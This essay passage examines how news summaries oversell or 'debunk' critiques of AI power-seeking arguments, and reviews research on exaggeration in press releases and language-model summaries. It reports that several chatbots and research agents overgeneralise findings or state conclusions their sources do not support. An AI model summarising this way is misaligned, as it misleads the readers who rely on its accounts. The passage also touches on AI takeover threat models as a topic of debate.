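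The made-up numbers used earlier show roughly how much each error could change someone's beliefs. If the word "validation" convinced the person whose estimate of catastrophe fell to 0.27 after reading the critics that the argument from instrumental convergence was certainly sound, their estimate would rise by 0.63, to 0.9. If the word "myth" convinced them that there was no danger, it would fall by 0.27, to zero. Overselling would therefore change this person's estimate more than debunking would.

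The larger change in probability isn't necessarily the more harmful one. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. At a probability of 0.27, it is worth paying up to 2.7 per cent of what the catastrophe would cost. At 0.9 the limit is 9 per cent, and at zero it is nothing. Someone moved to 0.9 by overselling would therefore accept some precautions that cost too much, and someone moved to zero by debunking would refuse even the cheapest. Debunking is probably the worse error when deciding whether to test AI models before release, but overselling could easily be worse when deciding whether to halt all AI research for decades. People can lift an unnecessary ban, although they don't get the lost years back, while permanent disempowerment would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

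Overselling could also make debunking more persuasive. Several of the researchers Hadshar interviewed said that empirical evidence was only a small part of their reason for concern. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote one of the later theorems, gave theoretical or conceptual arguments perhaps 60 per cent of the weight and empirical examples 40, though she said she had no real basis for the numbers. Someone who relies that heavily on theory and believes mathematicians have settled the question may abandon too much of their concern on learning that they haven't. This is a guess about how people react, and none of the documented cases tests it.

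## How qualifications get lost in summaries and what preserves them

No known study has measured how often summaries exaggerate philosophical critiques of AI risk. Existing studies of exaggeration mostly cover medicine, with some from other sciences. They can't be used to estimate the rate for critiques like Thorstad's, but they show at which stages qualifications tend to disappear, and one experiment tested whether more careful wording survives.

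### From journal article to news story

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared the press releases with the corresponding journal articles and with the 668 news stories that followed. Using the articles as the baseline, they measured whether the press releases and news stories went beyond them, not whether the articles were right.

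The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice than the article gave, a stronger causal claim than the article drew from a correlation, and conclusions about humans that went beyond what the article drew from research on animals, cells or simulations. On their seven-step scale of causal claims, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is the third step and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is the seventh.

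| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The first column covers only the press releases to which each kind applied (213, 182 and 105 respectively).

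Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release, which scientists usually help to draft and have to approve. This doesn't prove that the press releases caused it. Sumner and colleagues point out that some articles may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could make the same mistake independently. Journalists also added some exaggeration of their own. When the press release didn't go beyond the article, between 10 and 18 per cent of news stories still did.

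Exaggeration in press releases brought little or no extra news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57 per cent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of those without. The gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration. None of the three gaps was statistically significant, though a small benefit is still possible.

### A trial of more careful wording

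In *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers then tried to change what press releases said. Nine press offices sent them 312 draft press releases about health research, which they randomly assigned to four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, using words like "may" for a correlation and a direct causal claim for an experiment. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

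The randomised comparison showed little effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the researchers had set out to improve the main claims, and in 52 per cent when they hadn't. The gain came from the group that got both suggestions. In the group that got only the suggestion about main claims, the figure was 49 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in the control group. The differences in the stories' main claims and in the number of caveats were small enough to be due to chance.

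One reason is that the press offices had already become more careful, so the trial was comparing careful press releases with slightly more careful ones. In the final press releases about observational studies, 91 per cent of main claims were suitably cautious where the researchers had set out to improve them, compared with 82 per cent in the rest. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement.

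Adams and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, based on what the final press releases contained. The differences were much larger, but this comparison was not randomised, so press releases with careful wording may differ from the rest in other ways. For observational studies, 64 per cent of news stories had a cautious main claim when the press release had one, compared with 34 per cent when it didn't. A separate caveat about cause and effect appeared in 20 per cent of stories when the press release had one, and almost never otherwise.

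In the trial, even when a press release spelled out the caveat, four in five stories left it out. Cautious wording in the main claim seems to have survived better, which suggests that authors should put a qualification inside the claim rather than in a separate sentence, though the trial wasn't designed to compare the two. PulseAugur's summary of Thorstad fits the pattern. It kept the idea of a "strong" version of the thesis, which is part of his main claim, but left out his separate remark that he may not have covered every argument. However, PulseAugur may have worked from the abstract alone, which doesn't include that remark.

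The added caution did not detectably reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55 per cent of press releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had tried to improve their main claims. This suggests that journalists don't ignore cautious findings, but it doesn't show whether readers would click on a less striking headline.

### Summaries by language models

Research on machine-written summaries applies more closely to PulseAugur and, probably, Machine Brief. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek, for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Science* and *Nature*.

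A conclusion counted as generalised if it used a generic, described results in the present tense as though they held everywhere, or recommended an action. A generic is a statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most", such as "parental warmth is protective".

By this standard, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked each model to summarise the abstracts, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had generalised conclusions, as did 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's.

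Most models did worse when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. DeepSeek's number rose to 87, ChatGPT-4o's to 80 and LLaMA 3.3's to 93, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one wording, and a more specific instruction, such as to keep every "may" and "some", could work better. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, did reduce generalised conclusions, but people who use the ordinary chat websites often can't change it.

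It is unclear why models generalise so much. Peters and Chin-Yee think people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that language models overestimate how credible generics are.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with human ones using 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. They found that the 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain generalised conclusions.

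That phrase is an exaggeration, because the figure behind it, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions. Odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68 per cent of the machine summaries had them, which is a little over twice as many. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts, the paper gives a figure of 39 times. That can't be a ratio of probabilities, because a fifth of the original medical abstracts already had generalised conclusions. Sumner and colleagues avoid the problem by giving percentages alongside their odds ratios.

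Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for scientific summaries because the summaries by Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. This advice also needs a qualification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised conclusions from the medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, but Peters and Chin-Yee count only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different from the originals. Neither model would differ significantly under the stricter threshold they set for this analysis.

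The main finding still holds after these corrections, because an increase from 20 generalised conclusions to 65 or 89 is large however one expresses it. But the comparison with people provides little evidence about Machine Brief, because *Journal Watch* employs experts who write for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that writers in press or marketing offices may exaggerate more. A human writer in a hurry might also have called instrumental convergence a myth.

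Their measure would also need changes before anyone used it on philosophy. Philosophers usually state their conclusions in the present tense, so a summary in the present tense doesn't broaden the claim. Generics do matter, because "AI seeks power" could mean that some, most or all AI systems do. Turning a description into a recommendation is the change closest to Machine Brief's advice not to "chase shadows", and it was the rarest. It occurred in between 0.5 and 5 per cent of summaries from the four older models for which the paper gives a breakdown.

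### Headlines about the study, and newer models

Journalists and press officers also had to summarise this study. Live Science's headline, *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, is a generic claim of the kind Peters and Chin-Yee warn about. The article calls the newest models "especially guilty" but omits that GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude models showed no significant tendency to overgeneralise. Peters's own university kept the word "most" in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Dolan (2025) kept "often" and "may" in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*. Three headlines are too few to support a general conclusion, but they show that a qualification can be as short as one word.

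Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and no known study has replicated their work with 2026 models. The closest is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), which examines AI agents that write reports based on sources. It finds that several state-of-the-art agents frequently write oversimplified statements, or conclusions that the evidence they cite doesn't really support. It also finds that the agents don't engage properly with the documents they cite, and suggests that more thorough reading would help. Newer systems therefore still have this kind of problem, but the task and measure differ from Peters and Chin-Yee's, so the result can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

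Reading only the abstract can also cause problems. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion, but not in the social sciences and humanities, so there is no reason to assume that philosophers' abstracts overstate their papers. Gallow's abstract is more cautious than his discussion. But an abstract can still omit what survives the critique, as Thorstad's does. Someone who reads only his abstract can accurately describe what he attacks and still mislead people about what remains.

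### Four questions for a reader or writer

Anyone who reads or writes a summary of a critique can check it against the original with four questions.

1. **Which claim did the author attack?** "Instrumental convergence" can mean that power is useful for most goals, that many agents would seek it, or that they would seek it to the point of catastrophe. The answer should also say whether the claim concerns a mathematical model or real AI systems.
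2. **Did the author undercut the claim or rebut it?** "Does not establish" and "fails to show" usually signal undercutting. An author who calls a claim false should have given reasons to think so, and it is worth checking, because Gallow's results don't support his "mostly false".
3. **What does the author say survives?** This is often in the introduction or the final section.
4. **Is the policy advice the author's?** If the summary recommends something, the original should contain the same recommendation, at about the same strength.

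The questions cover the four changes of meaning (scope, strength, subject and consequence) that occur in both overselling and debunking. Readers can also use them on a summary of a theorem, with "prove" in place of "attack" in the first question and "prove or merely support" in the second.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has another checklist that includes six questions about certainty in summaries, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" and "suggests" or presents a speculative idea as an established fact. Questions like these could catch a summary that changes "not established" to "myth". But a summary could match its source's confidence and still describe the wrong version of the thesis, so the first question in the list above is also needed.

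Nobody has tested whether the four questions make summaries more accurate. Answering them also takes some work, since the third usually requires opening the paper.

### Rewriting the "myth" headline

Machine Brief ran an article headlined "Debunking AI's Quest for Power: The Instrumental Convergence Myth". The article probably retells Thorstad's paper.

He attacked the claim of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the headline names instrumental convergence as a whole. The words "debunking" and "myth" also imply that he showed a claim to be false, when he undercut the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

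Thorstad accepts that agents may seek power in the broad sense of being better able to achieve their goals. He also suggests that researchers who want to improve the argument from power-seeking work out what exactly people mean when they say AI systems will seek power, and how power-seeking in that sense would lead to catastrophe. Calling this a myth, as the headline does, implies that there would be little point in such work.

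The headline contains no policy advice, but the article does, and the advice about shadows isn't Thorstad's.

An accurate replacement could be:

> Philosopher Faults Leading Arguments That AI Will Try to Seize Power

This version is two words longer than the original. "Leading" keeps Thorstad's limit on which arguments he examined, and "faults" conveys criticism without implying that their conclusion is false. "Try to seize power" is closer to the catastrophic version of the thesis than "quest for power", which could also describe ordinary ambition. Naming a philosopher shows that the article reports one person's argument, not an experiment or a consensus.

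The replacement isn't perfect. "AI" is still a generic, so readers can't tell how many systems the arguments are about, and there is no space for what survives. The article's opening summary could supply both:

David Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems don't show that a wide range of AI agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. He says finding better support for such fears has become more urgent.

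Machine Brief would also have to name Thorstad and link to his paper so that readers could check the answers. If the article wasn't based on his paper, the new headline would be wrong too, and Machine Brief would need to say whose argument it was reporting.
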